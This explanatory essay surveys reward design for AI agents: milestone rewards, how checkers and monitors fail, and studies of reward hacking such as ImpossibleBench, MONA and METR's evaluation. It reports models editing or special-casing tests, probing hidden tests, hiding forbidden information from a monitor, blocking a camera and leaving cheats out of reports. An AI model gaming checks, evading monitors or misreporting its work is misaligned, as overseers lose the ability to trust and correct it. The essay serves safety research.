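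BEACON also beat GRPO on ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments (45.3% against 21.1%). But the simulators make milestones unusually easy to check. ALFWorld prints a message when the agent picks up an object, and ScienceWorld reports completed subgoals. A company that trains an agent to fix software or plan an event has no such messages and would need a checker more like MiRA's, which makes errors much more often. All of these attempts also end after at most a few dozen steps, so the tasks are only relatively long.

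### What these rewards could encourage

None of the three methods takes back subgoal rewards both when the agent loses progress and when the attempt ends, so none is guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged.

BEACON gives a bonus for each milestone and never takes it back. Its detector, as defined, checks only whether a single step completed a subgoal. If nothing records earlier pick-ups, an agent can earn another bonus by putting the apple down and picking it up again. The comparison within segments would even favour this repetition. Suppose one attempt heats the apple in five actions, while another spends two actions putting it down and picking it up again. With R = 1, the repeated pick-up gets an average credit of +0.035 per action and heating the apple gets −0.035, because the shorter segment counts as more efficient.

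The safeguard is the comparison of whole attempts. If the attempt that heats the apple is the only one of eight to complete the task, its actions get an extra 2.65 and those of the other attempts lose 0.38, which easily outweighs the segment credit. If all eight fail, the comparison has no effect. Wang and colleagues report no test of whether BEACON's agents collected milestones repeatedly. The high success rates suggest this wasn't a serious problem on these tasks, but success fell to 23.4% without the safeguard, as we'd expect if agents can reach milestones without completing the task.

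MiRA's reward is a difference in progress scores, so an agent that goes back and forth gains nothing. It has two other gaps. First, the progress score doesn't return to 0 at the end, so a failed attempt keeps what it has earned. Suppose one policy always completes every subgoal and always fails, for a total of α. Another succeeds with probability p, which gives 1 + α, and makes no progress when it fails. Without discounting, training favours the second policy only if

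$$p > \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

This threshold is 23% for α = 0.3, 33% for 0.5 and 44% for 0.8. The model began reinforcement learning with a success rate of about 31%, and milestone rewards helped at 0.3 but did harm at 0.5 and 0.8. The calculation is too crude to prove that the threshold explains these results, but it shows how a heavier milestone reward can do harm where a lighter one helps.

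Second, MiRA uses the plain difference in progress even though its discount factor is 0.9. An agent that notices it has opened the wrong invoice loses reward as soon as it goes back, and regains the same amount later, when it counts for less. If its progress drops from 0.75 to 0.5 and recovers three steps later, correcting the mistake lowers its total discounted reward by about 0.02, a small penalty next to the reward for success.

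Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MiRA doesn't strictly follow the rules for differences in potential, but they argue that its shaping rewards can't bias the agent away from the task, partly because a separate critic, which learns only from final success, estimates the value of each state. This separation removes a protection, because value estimates that never include the shaping rewards can't come to cancel them out. Part of the credit for a step therefore continues to depend on whether the progress score rises, however long training lasts.

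Their analysis of failures is consistent with this concern but doesn't confirm it. After training with MiRA, the agent got stuck in about 21% of attempts, compared with 33% after imitation alone. But the share of attempts in which it stopped at the wrong place or with the wrong answer rose to about 31%. Such errors increased in all of the trained agents, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the reward given for finishing and to a judge that often accepts the right page without checking the answer. Letting the agent keep its progress score after a wrong answer would also encourage these errors. They report no run in which the score returned to 0 at the end, which could have separated these causes.

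MileGPO gives a bonus for a step towards a milestone but no penalty for a step back, the same asymmetry that made Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle ride in circles. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can change which policy is best. Several features make circling unlikely, though. The method credits each step separately instead of adding up the bonuses over an attempt, and the credit for being close to the goal favours progress. The bonus is also at most a quarter of the largest credit for closeness, and on ALFWorld the method reduces its influence further, to a fifth.

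Agents can also pass a milestone's check without doing what the milestone is meant to reward. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) found that an agent could meet a "fix and retry" requirement by running the same test again, and added penalties to prevent this. The check detected the retry but not whether the agent had fixed anything, much as the robot arm's check counted a flipped brick as a lifted one. Requiring a code change between the two runs would rule out rerunning the test on unchanged code, but an agent could meet that requirement by adding a comment.

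## Who decides that the solution has been reached, and how does that check fail?

In practice, a solution counts as reached when the checker accepts it. The most harmful failure is accepting a state that isn't a solution, because training can then teach the system to produce that state routinely. The risk is greatest on tasks where honest attempts rarely pass, since a shortcut that does pass gets more reward than honest work.

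### States accepted by mistake

The set of states that a checker accepts rarely matches the goal set. Suppose a checker for the river puzzle tests only whether the near bank is empty, and the attempt continues even if one passenger eats another. The farmer can take the cabbage over first, while the wolf eats the goat, and then come back for the wolf. This plan empties the near bank in three crossings. With γ = 0.9, its return is 0.81, compared with 0.53 for the real solution, so the best policy lets the wolf eat the goat.

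A checker can also reject a real solution. If it relies on a camera to confirm that all three passengers are on the far bank, it will reject a solved puzzle when the wolf blocks the view of the goat. This error never rewards a wrong state, but it lowers the reward for real solutions and so makes shortcuts relatively more rewarding.

Random errors do much less damage than consistent ones. If a checker gives the wrong verdict on a random 10% of attempts, a policy that always solves the task scores 0.9 on average and a policy that never solves it scores 0.1, so training still favours the right one. But if the checker always accepts one kind of failure, a policy that always fails that way scores 1.

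### How different checkers go wrong

| Checker | What it may wrongly accept | What it may wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|
| exact answer | a lucky guess, or a right answer from wrong reasoning | "six pounds" when the key says "£6" |
| unit tests | code that works only for the tested inputs | correct code, if a test is wrong |
| learned success classifier | an unfamiliar failure that looks like success | a success in unusual light |
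| goal image | a scene that resembles the picture where it doesn't matter | a solved scene with something irrelevant out of place |
| language model as judge | a long, confident answer or a plausible excuse | a right answer in a style it rates poorly |

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues that exact answers and unit tests, which have a reputation for being hard to fool, are narrow checks because they ignore how the model reached its result. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess passes 25% of the time. If the model can work out the answer only 20% of the time, it will pass more often by guessing.

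A robot's designer often has no program that can detect whether a plug is in its socket. One solution is to train a classifier on pictures of successes and failures. The vision-language model that Tan and colleagues used to judge success was usually right about recorded attempts. But a robot in training produces new attempts, and it gets the most reward for those the classifier scores highest, even if they are failures.

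Another way to check is to compare the camera's view with a picture of the goal. The picture doesn't show which parts of the scene matter. If it shows a cup on a shelf and the robot's arm at rest, a pixel-by-pixel comparison may give more credit for parking the arm than for moving the cup, because the arm fills more of the image. People make similar mistakes when they judge from images. DeepMind's 2020 overview of such cases includes a robot hand, trained on human ratings, that hovered between the camera and an object so that the hand appeared to be grasping the object.

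Language models can judge tasks that no fixed program can. But Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that a model trained on another model's judgments also learns to exploit the judge's blind spots and preferences in wording.

### When does training reinforce a shortcut?

Suppose honest attempts at a task pass the checker 20% of the time, and a shortcut passes 90% of the time without solving anything. At first the model takes the shortcut in 1% of attempts. In a simple form of training, the model learns to imitate the attempts that passed, so each round multiplies the odds of a shortcut by 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5.

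| Round | Attempts that use the shortcut | Attempts that pass | Attempts that solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 1 | 4% | 23% | 19% |
| 2 | 17% | 32% | 17% |
| 3 | 48% | 54% | 10% |
| 4 | 81% | 76% | 4% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 1% |

A designer who watches only the pass rate would think training was going very well. If honest attempts pass 95% of the time instead, each round multiplies the odds of a shortcut by 0.9 ÷ 0.95, and the share of shortcuts falls to about 0.8% after five rounds.

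The example assumes that the model gets no better at honest work, but in real training it may improve quickly enough for honest work to overtake the shortcut. Group-relative training uses a different formula, but it also favors the shortcut. If a task is impossible, honest attempts never pass, so only shortcuts get a positive advantage.

We should therefore expect models to game the checker mostly when a task is hard or impossible and an easy shortcut would pass the check.

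### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested how finished models behave on coding tasks whose tests contradict the task's description. A language model altered the tests, either by changing a single expected result or by adding a test that contradicted an existing one. Agents were told to follow the description and to stop if they found a flawed test. A correct program always fails the altered tests, so the share of tasks that a model passes is its cheating rate.

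OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks based on real software bugs when one test expected a wrong result, but on only 2.9% of short programming problems with the same kind of flaw. When two tests contradicted each other, it cheated on 54% of the bug-based tasks. Some models mostly edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others used special-casing, which means writing code that recognises the tested case and treats it differently.

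These rates show that models will cheat when they can't succeed honestly, but not that they cheat more on these tasks than on solvable ones, because passing a solvable task doesn't reveal whether the model cheated. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the altered versions of tasks that had originally been easier. This may be because an agent has to understand more of the code to cheat on a hard task. Honest attempts fail on every altered task, but some altered tasks are still easier to cheat on than others.

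*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), a small-lab preprint, supports this explanation. Ghosh gave the short problems to three of Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of the 90 tasks in which one test expected a wrong result, but on none of the 90 with contradictory tests. Both kinds of task are equally impossible, but adding one special case to the code can't satisfy two contradictory tests. Zhong and colleagues had found that stronger models generally cheated more, but here the larger Opus 5.5 cheated on only 5 of 180 tasks, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120.

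*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found that an impossible task isn't enough on its own to make reward hacking common. Its judges classified 57.1% of final solutions as reward hacking, and 82.5% in the worst group of tasks. The rate was only 16.3% for a task whose data contained nothing to learn, where an honest agent presumably had no way to score well.

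A better test of the prediction is to make the honest work harder without changing the shortcuts. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* with three games, including the word-guessing game Wordle. Agents could cheat by finding a file with the answer or exploiting a flaw in the game's code, and the program recorded each time they did. Most of the five models cheated more as the games got harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses.

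It's unclear whether agents cheat because they have failed. In Ghosh's experiments, 16 of 55 cheats appeared in the agent's first version of the code, before it had run any tests, and a run of failures didn't predict cheating. But in *Breaking Bad* (2026), where agents worked on software bugs that were impossible to fix, an internal signal that the authors interpret as the task going badly rose over the ten turns before a cheat and hardly changed in attempts without one. The length of the tasks may explain the difference. An agent can spot the contradiction in a short problem as soon as it reads the tests, but in a large program it may take many turns to discover that no honest solution works.

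### Cheating when an honest solution exists

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that an agent can finish without cheating, such as cleaning data, searching logs or speeding up a program. Each of the four families of tasks has six steps. A grader that the agent can't access recomputes the results, and fixed rules flag exploits in the agent's log. The most common exploits were making up intermediate results to skip work and taking answers from files meant for the grader.

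The benchmark also has hard versions of its tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts. An honest solution to these typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and the exploit rate was higher for all 13 models. Four of those models appear here.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
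| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

When agents had to complete several steps in a row, exploits became much more common once the chain reached the fifth step. This is the first step whose result the agent can't check, because the grader uses hidden data. Thaman suggests that agents have more reason to take shortcuts when they can't tell whether honest work has succeeded.

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and the same initial training on text. V3 then learned mainly from example answers, whereas R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero's exploit rate was more than 20 times V3's, and it was higher in all four families of tasks. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, but V3's examples may also have contributed to the gap by teaching it to follow instructions in ways that R1-Zero never learned. Claude Opus 4.5 had no recorded exploits on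 the standard tasks and the highest success rate of all 13 models, so exploits aren't simply a by-product of skill.

Some of the smallest figures are hard to reconcile with the number of runs. Thaman gives V3's rate in each family as 0.4% to 0.8%, based on ten instances of six steps each. That makes 60 results per family, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%. Adding all 35 chains to the count would only lower this to about 1%. Thaman plans to release the logs, which should show how he calculated the rates, but until then small differences between models mean little.

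### A list instead of a rule

A training experiment gives more direct evidence about the checker's role. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the rule that decides which trains go east. If a train with a red car goes east and one with a blue car goes west, the rule might be that trains with a red car go east. A model can instead list the eastbound trains by name, which gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle but can't be used to predict the direction of any other train.

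The first checker tests only whether the answer gives the right direction for each train, so it accepts the list of names. The second renames the trains and cars but leaves their colours and other properties unchanged, so a real rule still works but a list of the old names fails. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut.

The GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which were trained with rewards from automatic checkers, took such shortcuts. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which Helff and colleagues classify as trained without such rewards, took none. Of the 498 shortcuts, 458 were in the harder half of the levels. GPT-5-mini took more shortcuts when it used more computation, with 0 at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some answers disguised the list as a rule, such as one that described the eastbound trains as those that contain one of several named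 cars.

Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of one model identically, except that a different checker determined each copy's reward. The gap between the two scores opened partway through training and kept growing with the first checker, but stayed close to zero with the second. This is much stronger evidence that the checker caused the gap than a comparison of finished models would be. However, the experiment used only one kind of puzzle, and the researchers leave open whether the result extends to other kinds of reasoning.

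### What counts as solved changes the score

The same gap affects anyone who tries to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up, counting as cheating any exploitation of bugs in the test environment or use of methods that the task doesn't allow.

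| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| as failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Scoring a cheat as either a failure or a success assumes something about what the model could have done honestly. Counting cheats as failures may underrate the model, because a model can cheat on a task it could have solved, while counting them as successes treats everything the checker accepts as a solution.

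Leaving out attempts where the model cheated inflates its success rate if models cheat mostly on hard tasks. Suppose a model solves 50 tasks out of 100, fails 30 and cheats on 20 that it couldn't have solved. Its real success rate is 50%, but leaving out the cheats gives 62.5%. In METR's case, leaving them out also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

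### Hidden tests and stricter checks

In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those tasks. Read-only access worked well against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited the tests, but it doesn't prevent models from writing code that special-cases them.

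AI systems can also learn about tests that are meant to be hidden. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about one task's hidden tests. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, their most common reason for joining in was to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

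Thaman made the whole environment stricter by removing agents' access to files they didn't need, putting the grader's files out of bounds, and having the program verify each step. Across all models, exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). No single measure reduced exploits by more than about 42%, but together the measures reduced them by 88%. They target known exploits, and Thaman expects them to become less effective as models find subtler exploits.

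A check that eliminates one shortcut can leave another. The renaming test for the train puzzles catches any list of names. But a model could instead list the eastbound trains by their properties, such as "the one with a short red car and a long blue car", and such a list would pass the test. Helff and colleagues don't report that any model did this.

### A second checker

Adding an independent checker helps only if it catches enough of what the first one misses. In the earlier example, shortcuts pass the first checker 90% of the time and honest attempts pass 20% of the time. If shortcuts caught by the second checker earn no reward, it has to catch more than about 78% of those that pass the first before honest work earns more reward on average. If honest attempts pass only 5% of the time, it has to catch more than about 94%.

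Zhong and colleagues had language models look for cheating in the records of agents' work. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on short programming problems, but only 42% to 65% on bug-fixing tasks. In one case, a monitor accepted an agent's excuse that it had written the wrong behaviour for "backward compatibility". With the figures in the example, the monitors would catch enough cheating for honest work to earn more reward on average than cheating on the short problems, but not on the bug-fixing tasks.

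Penalizing caught shortcuts lowers the catch rate that the second checker needs. In the example, if a caught shortcut scores −1 instead of 0, the required rate is only 39%, or 50% when the task is impossible. But the penalty also falls on any honest agent that the checker wrongly flags. All these calculations use catch rates from before training, and those rates may drop because a policy trained against a checker can shift to shortcuts the checker misses.

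Adding a second checker doesn't always catch more cheats. In Ghosh's main comparison, a language-model judge caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules applied to the record of the agent's actions caught 27 of them. The cheats were all plain special cases, which is probably why the judge did so much better than the monitors did on software bugs.

### Reviewers, warnings and a way out

Having people review every training attempt is too expensive, but they can check a sample. Thaman examined 50 runs that his rules had flagged and 50 that they hadn't, and found three false alarms and no missed exploits. With a sample that small, the rules could still be missing exploits in up to about 6% of the unflagged runs, which is as high as the exploit rate he measured before making the environment stricter.

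Announcing a review can be enough to change what an agent does. Ghosh added one sentence at a time to Claude Sonnet 5.5's instructions and compared its behaviour on the same 60 impossible tasks.

| Added sentence | Tasks with cheating |
|---|---|
| none | 22 |
| an AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| a person will review the work | 6 |
| the session is recorded | 6 |
| don't write special cases for the tests | 1 |

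The plain instruction worked at least as well as any mention of being watched, and the model solved about as many of the original tasks as before. Instructions worked less well in other studies. In *BAITBENCH*, telling agents to keep their results valid reduced hacking by only about 6 percentage points, and one model hacked more. Roth and colleagues found that explicitly forbidding hacks reduced them in all five models but didn't eliminate them.

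Instructions can also increase cheating by revealing what the checker will accept. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to cheat on it. When the instructions included the true statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

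Vaid also tested an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the reviewer didn't stop agents from trying to cheat. When agents could see a teammate's cheat in a shared record, nearly always labelled "rejected", 59 of 172 still cheated.

Another approach is to give the agent an honest option when it can't succeed. Zhong and colleagues let agents end an attempt by flagging the task for a person. On the software bugs with contradictory tests, this reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. In training, the designer would also have to decide how much to reward a flag. If every flag earns 0.3, a model that expects to succeed less than 30% of the time gets more reward on average by giving up, even on tasks it could learn to solve. If flags earn nothing, a shortcut that sometimes passes still earns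 more on average than flagging.

Asking the agent can also reveal cheating. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agents disclosed the special case in all 55 cheats. Without being asked, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned it in none of their 52 cheats. These reports did not affect any reward. If a designer used them to withhold reward from agents that admitted cheating, training would favour agents that cheated and left it out of the report.

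## Is it safer to reward the steps or the result?

Rewarding only the result is safer when the checker covers everything the designer cares about and the agent can't influence the checker. Otherwise, rewarding steps can be safer if an overseer can judge each step before seeing its outcome and later rewards don't reinforce that step. The evidence for this comes from small experiments, and rewarding steps this way sacrifices some performance.

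### The argument for results

The case for rewarding only the result has three premises:

1. Every extra reward gives the agent something else to exploit.
2. A finished result is often easier to check than the steps that led to it.
3. A designer who rewards only the result doesn't need to know the route, so the agent can find a better one than the designer would have.

If all the premises hold, the designer should build one good checker for the result and reward only the result. Some language models learned to pad their reasoning with worthless steps, which supports the first premise. The second is clearly true in mathematics, where a program can check an answer against a key, but judging a step takes a person or a learned model.

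Go illustrates the third. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the grandmaster Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that no human overseer could have predicted how good this "Move 37" was. A reward based on human judgement of each move would have discouraged it.

The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that leads to a win is good. But when the reward is only roughly right, a strange move that earns a lot may be brilliant or may exploit a mistake in the reward. Farquhar and colleagues don't think people can always tell which.

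### The argument for steps

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun make the opposite case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), a post for Ought, their research organisation. Their safety argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers can't measure everything they want from a long task, such as the absence of side effects they would dislike if they understood them. They have to reward something measurable instead.
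2. The measurement doesn't fully separate results that are good from results that look good.
3. A capable enough system will at some point find it easier to improve the measurement by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the work.
4. If people reward each step because they understand why it makes sense, and nobody trains the system on the final measurement, training gives it no reason to tamper.

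They compare this with the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. Rewarding steps also lets developers train systems for tasks such as 30-year forecasts, where the result comes too late to use as a reward.

A long chain of actions makes the problem worse, because each action can look reasonable on its own. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the example of a medical system that games its performance figures by ordering unnecessary tests. A doctor could defend each order, and the gaming is visible only in the overall pattern. Rewarding the system for good figures at the end of the year would reinforce the whole pattern.

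The fourth premise is the weakest, since it requires people to divide a task into steps that they can judge separately. Stuhlmüller and Byun show how this might work for a review of medical studies, where an assistant would clarify the question, search for papers, check each one for bias and combine the rest. They admit that training a whole system on one measure nearly always gives a better score on that measure, and that systems trained this way had already displaced more structured ones in image recognition and language. One commenter on Ought's post objects that people have limited time for supervision and might better spend it specifying the result.

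### The vase in the way

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, gives the standard example of a side effect. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water is in its path. Suppose the direct route takes 6 steps and breaks the vase, while the detour takes 8. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.99, the direct route has a return of 0.951 and the detour 0.932. The robot takes the direct route because its return is 0.019 higher and breaking the vase doesn't reduce the reward.

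A designer can add a penalty for breaking this vase, but not for every object in every room. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed a general penalty in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). It measures how easily the agent can get from its present state x to any other state s:

$$R(x; s) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;s)}\big]$$

Here N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get there. With γ = 1, R is the highest probability of ever reaching s. The penalty compares x with a baseline state b, which is roughly where things would stand if the agent had done nothing. It averages the losses over all states:

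$$d(x; b) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_s \max\big(R(b; s) - R(x; s),\ 0\big)$$

If the vase is intact in half of all states, breaking it makes those states permanently unreachable, and d is 0.5. Walking round the vase incurs no penalty, because the robot can always walk back. Even if the penalty for breaking the vase applies only once, a weight of about 0.04 is enough to make the robot take the longer route.

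The choice of baseline causes its own problems. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. If the baseline is what would have happened without the robot, the robot may undo its own good work. For example, a robot rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt could collect the reward and then put the vase back, since the vase would have broken without the robot. The "stepwise" baseline avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

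Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a related penalty in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). The penalty is based on how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Gains count as well as losses, so the penalty also discourages an agent from seizing resources or disabling its off switch. In small grid worlds, the penalty made the agent more cautious even when the other goals were randomly generated.

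Both penalties also discourage irreversible changes that the designer wants, such as cracking eggs for a cake, so someone still has to choose how much weight to give the penalty. And an agent in the real world can't calculate how reachable every state is.

### Would the agent stop once it has succeeded?

Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even a limited goal can be unsafe, because an agent that has reached it may still find more to do. His example is an AI whose only goal is to make a million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted or its sensors may be faulty. Counting again or making a few spare paperclips would make success slightly more likely. Nothing else has any value under its goal, so even a tiny increase in that probability justifies using any amount of resources.

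One reply is to make time costly. An agent that is 99.9% sure of success gains from spending k more steps on becoming certain only if

$$\gamma^k > 0.999$$

With γ = 0.99, even one extra step isn't worthwhile, but with γ = 0.999999, the agent would take about 1,000. Discounting therefore limits the extra effort but doesn't remove the reason for it.

Another reply is to give the reward once and end the episode, so that the agent has nothing to gain afterwards. It can still try to make the checker's verdict more certain beforehand. Giving a reward of 1 for every step spent in the goal set makes the problem much worse. Suppose that on each step there is a 1% chance that someone permanently undoes the work. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, an unguarded solution is worth 91 and a perfectly guarded one 1,000, so the agent would give up its reward for almost 2,400 steps to build the guard.

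A designer might also tell the agent to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Bostrom answers that both modest and enormous plans can meet this standard. Jessica Taylor's "quantilizers" (2015) address that objection by choosing at random from, say, the best tenth of the plans that a person might propose. If people would pick a disastrous plan once in a million times, the agent picks it at most once in 100,000. But the agent rarely finds a plan that people wouldn't have thought of.

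Bostrom's argument also assumes an agent that weighs every action by its effect on the goal. Training doesn't necessarily produce one.

### Judging a step by its promise

MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose, changes which rewards reinforce an action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow. In MONA, it gets credit only for

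$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)$$

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how much the action will help later. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look promising to the overseer.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return only by combining at least two steps. Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It gets one reward if the tests are correct and another if the program passes them. If the tests are correct but far too simple, the second reward is easy to earn.

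| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| too simple | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favours the simple tests even though it rewards both steps. MONA alone favours neither simple nor thorough tests, but an overseer who values thoroughness can make it favour the thorough ones. The hack is the best policy under these rewards, and potential-based shaping would not help because it would preserve that policy.

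### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards in the two that used language models.

One of them was the programming task above, in which a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests and then the program. The researchers trained it ten times with each method. With ordinary training, the model wrote simple tests and earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on separate tests that it never saw. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, which may have affected what it learned.

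In the second environment, the same model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers made up the data so that the sign of the applicant's cash flow gave the right decision 70% of the time and nationality gave it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The model from ordinary training scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet it hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's debt-to-income ratio as very low, although her expenses were only $355 below her income. For an English teacher with the same figures, it stressed how little she had left. When the researchers swapped the nationalities in the applications, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's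 performance barely changed, and was about as good as possible without the forbidden information.

The penalty may not be what taught the model to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign and rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still hid it. They think the model already avoided mentioning nationality before training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and earn nearly twice as much. Agents that considered only the next step didn't learn to block the camera, but agents with a longer horizon did. When the researchers added errors to the overseer's estimates, the agent needed a longer horizon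 to do the task well. Even when the errors were large, the researchers found a horizon that gave good performance without hacking.

### What MONA costs and where it stops working

Almost by definition, a system trained with MONA gets less reward than one trained the ordinary way, and it would probably never have found AlphaGo's Move 37. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended more monitoring instead. They developed it for systems whose cheating people could no longer detect.

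It also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write special cases for the tests within its second step. Designers therefore have to keep steps small enough to judge. The agent still has a reason to make an action look more promising than it is, because the overseer's approval is part of its reward.

The overseer must not base approval on what actually happened. In the loan task, the researchers calculated approval by having a fixed copy of the model finish the decision and then scoring the result. The hidden signals came back because the fixed copy responded to the tone of the summaries.

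By MONA's standard, much of the earlier work on reasoning rewards results. For example, the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues depend on whether another model reaches the right answer when it finishes the solution. Rewarding results does little harm in mathematics, where the model being trained can't change the answer key, but it would bring back the hack in the loan task.

Heath's follow-up used the Camera Dropbox code. Without repeating the training, Heath confirmed from data released by Farquhar's team that a neural network hacked in 91.5% of attempts after ordinary training and in none after MONA. He then replaced the overseer's exact estimates with a learned model that predicted whether an action was part of intended behaviour or hacking. His best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of attempts, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent.

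That doesn't show that learned approval is safe. Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs. It could barely push a box, so it hadn't had much chance to discover the hack. Most of his configurations also had only one run. Longer training could lead to good behaviour or to hacking.

### Penalties for known bad steps

A less drastic option keeps the reward for the result and adds penalties for steps that the designer knows to be bad. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, propose this for agents that make phone calls and handle support tickets. A reward for the result doesn't teach such an agent to call only during business hours, because a late call can resolve the dispute just as well. (Li works at Pine AI, which offers an AI assistant that makes such calls, and a coding agent carried out the experiments and wrote the paper under the authors'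 direction.)

They start from group-relative training, in which a group of attempts with equal scores teaches the model nothing. If an attempt's score is its outcome O plus β times a score Φ for its steps, the variance within the group is

$$\text{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\text{Cov}(O, \Phi)$$

When every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, only the middle term can differ from zero. A step score then adds information only if it varies between attempts in the group. Penalties usually vary, since an untrained agent makes a given mistake in some attempts but not others. Mistakes are also easier to detect than progress. A simple rule can recognise a command that deletes a database, but it can't tell whether a negotiation is going well.

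Li and Shi tested this on TerminalBench, where an agent types commands into a real computer system. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with each reward.

| | Result only | Result and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |

With the penalties, the agent did far less damage without becoming passive. It is much less clear whether they lowered its success rate. Results varied so much between runs that the data are roughly compatible with anything from a small gain to a drop of 12 percentage points, which would bring the rate to zero. On artificial administration and customer-service tasks, where success rates were high, penalties reduced rule-breaking from nearly every episode to almost none without clearly lowering success.

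### When penalties stand alone

An agent that can only lose reward does best by doing nothing. The farmer who let the wolf eat the goat to avoid more penalties had the same incentive. Li and Shi trained a model with 30 billion parameters to prove theorems, penalising every failed proof step and giving no reward for success. In all three runs, its success rate fell to almost zero. Adding a reward for valid progress rescued only one of three further runs.

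Keeping the reward for the result doesn't always prevent this. As long as every attempt fails, the model may learn only from the penalty. Li and Shi therefore also reward the correct alternative to each forbidden action, and begin training with a few examples of an agent following the rules. In simulated airline customer service, general rules such as confirming before acting still made the agent stop acting. Rules from the airline's own policy avoided that but worked no better than rewarding the result alone.

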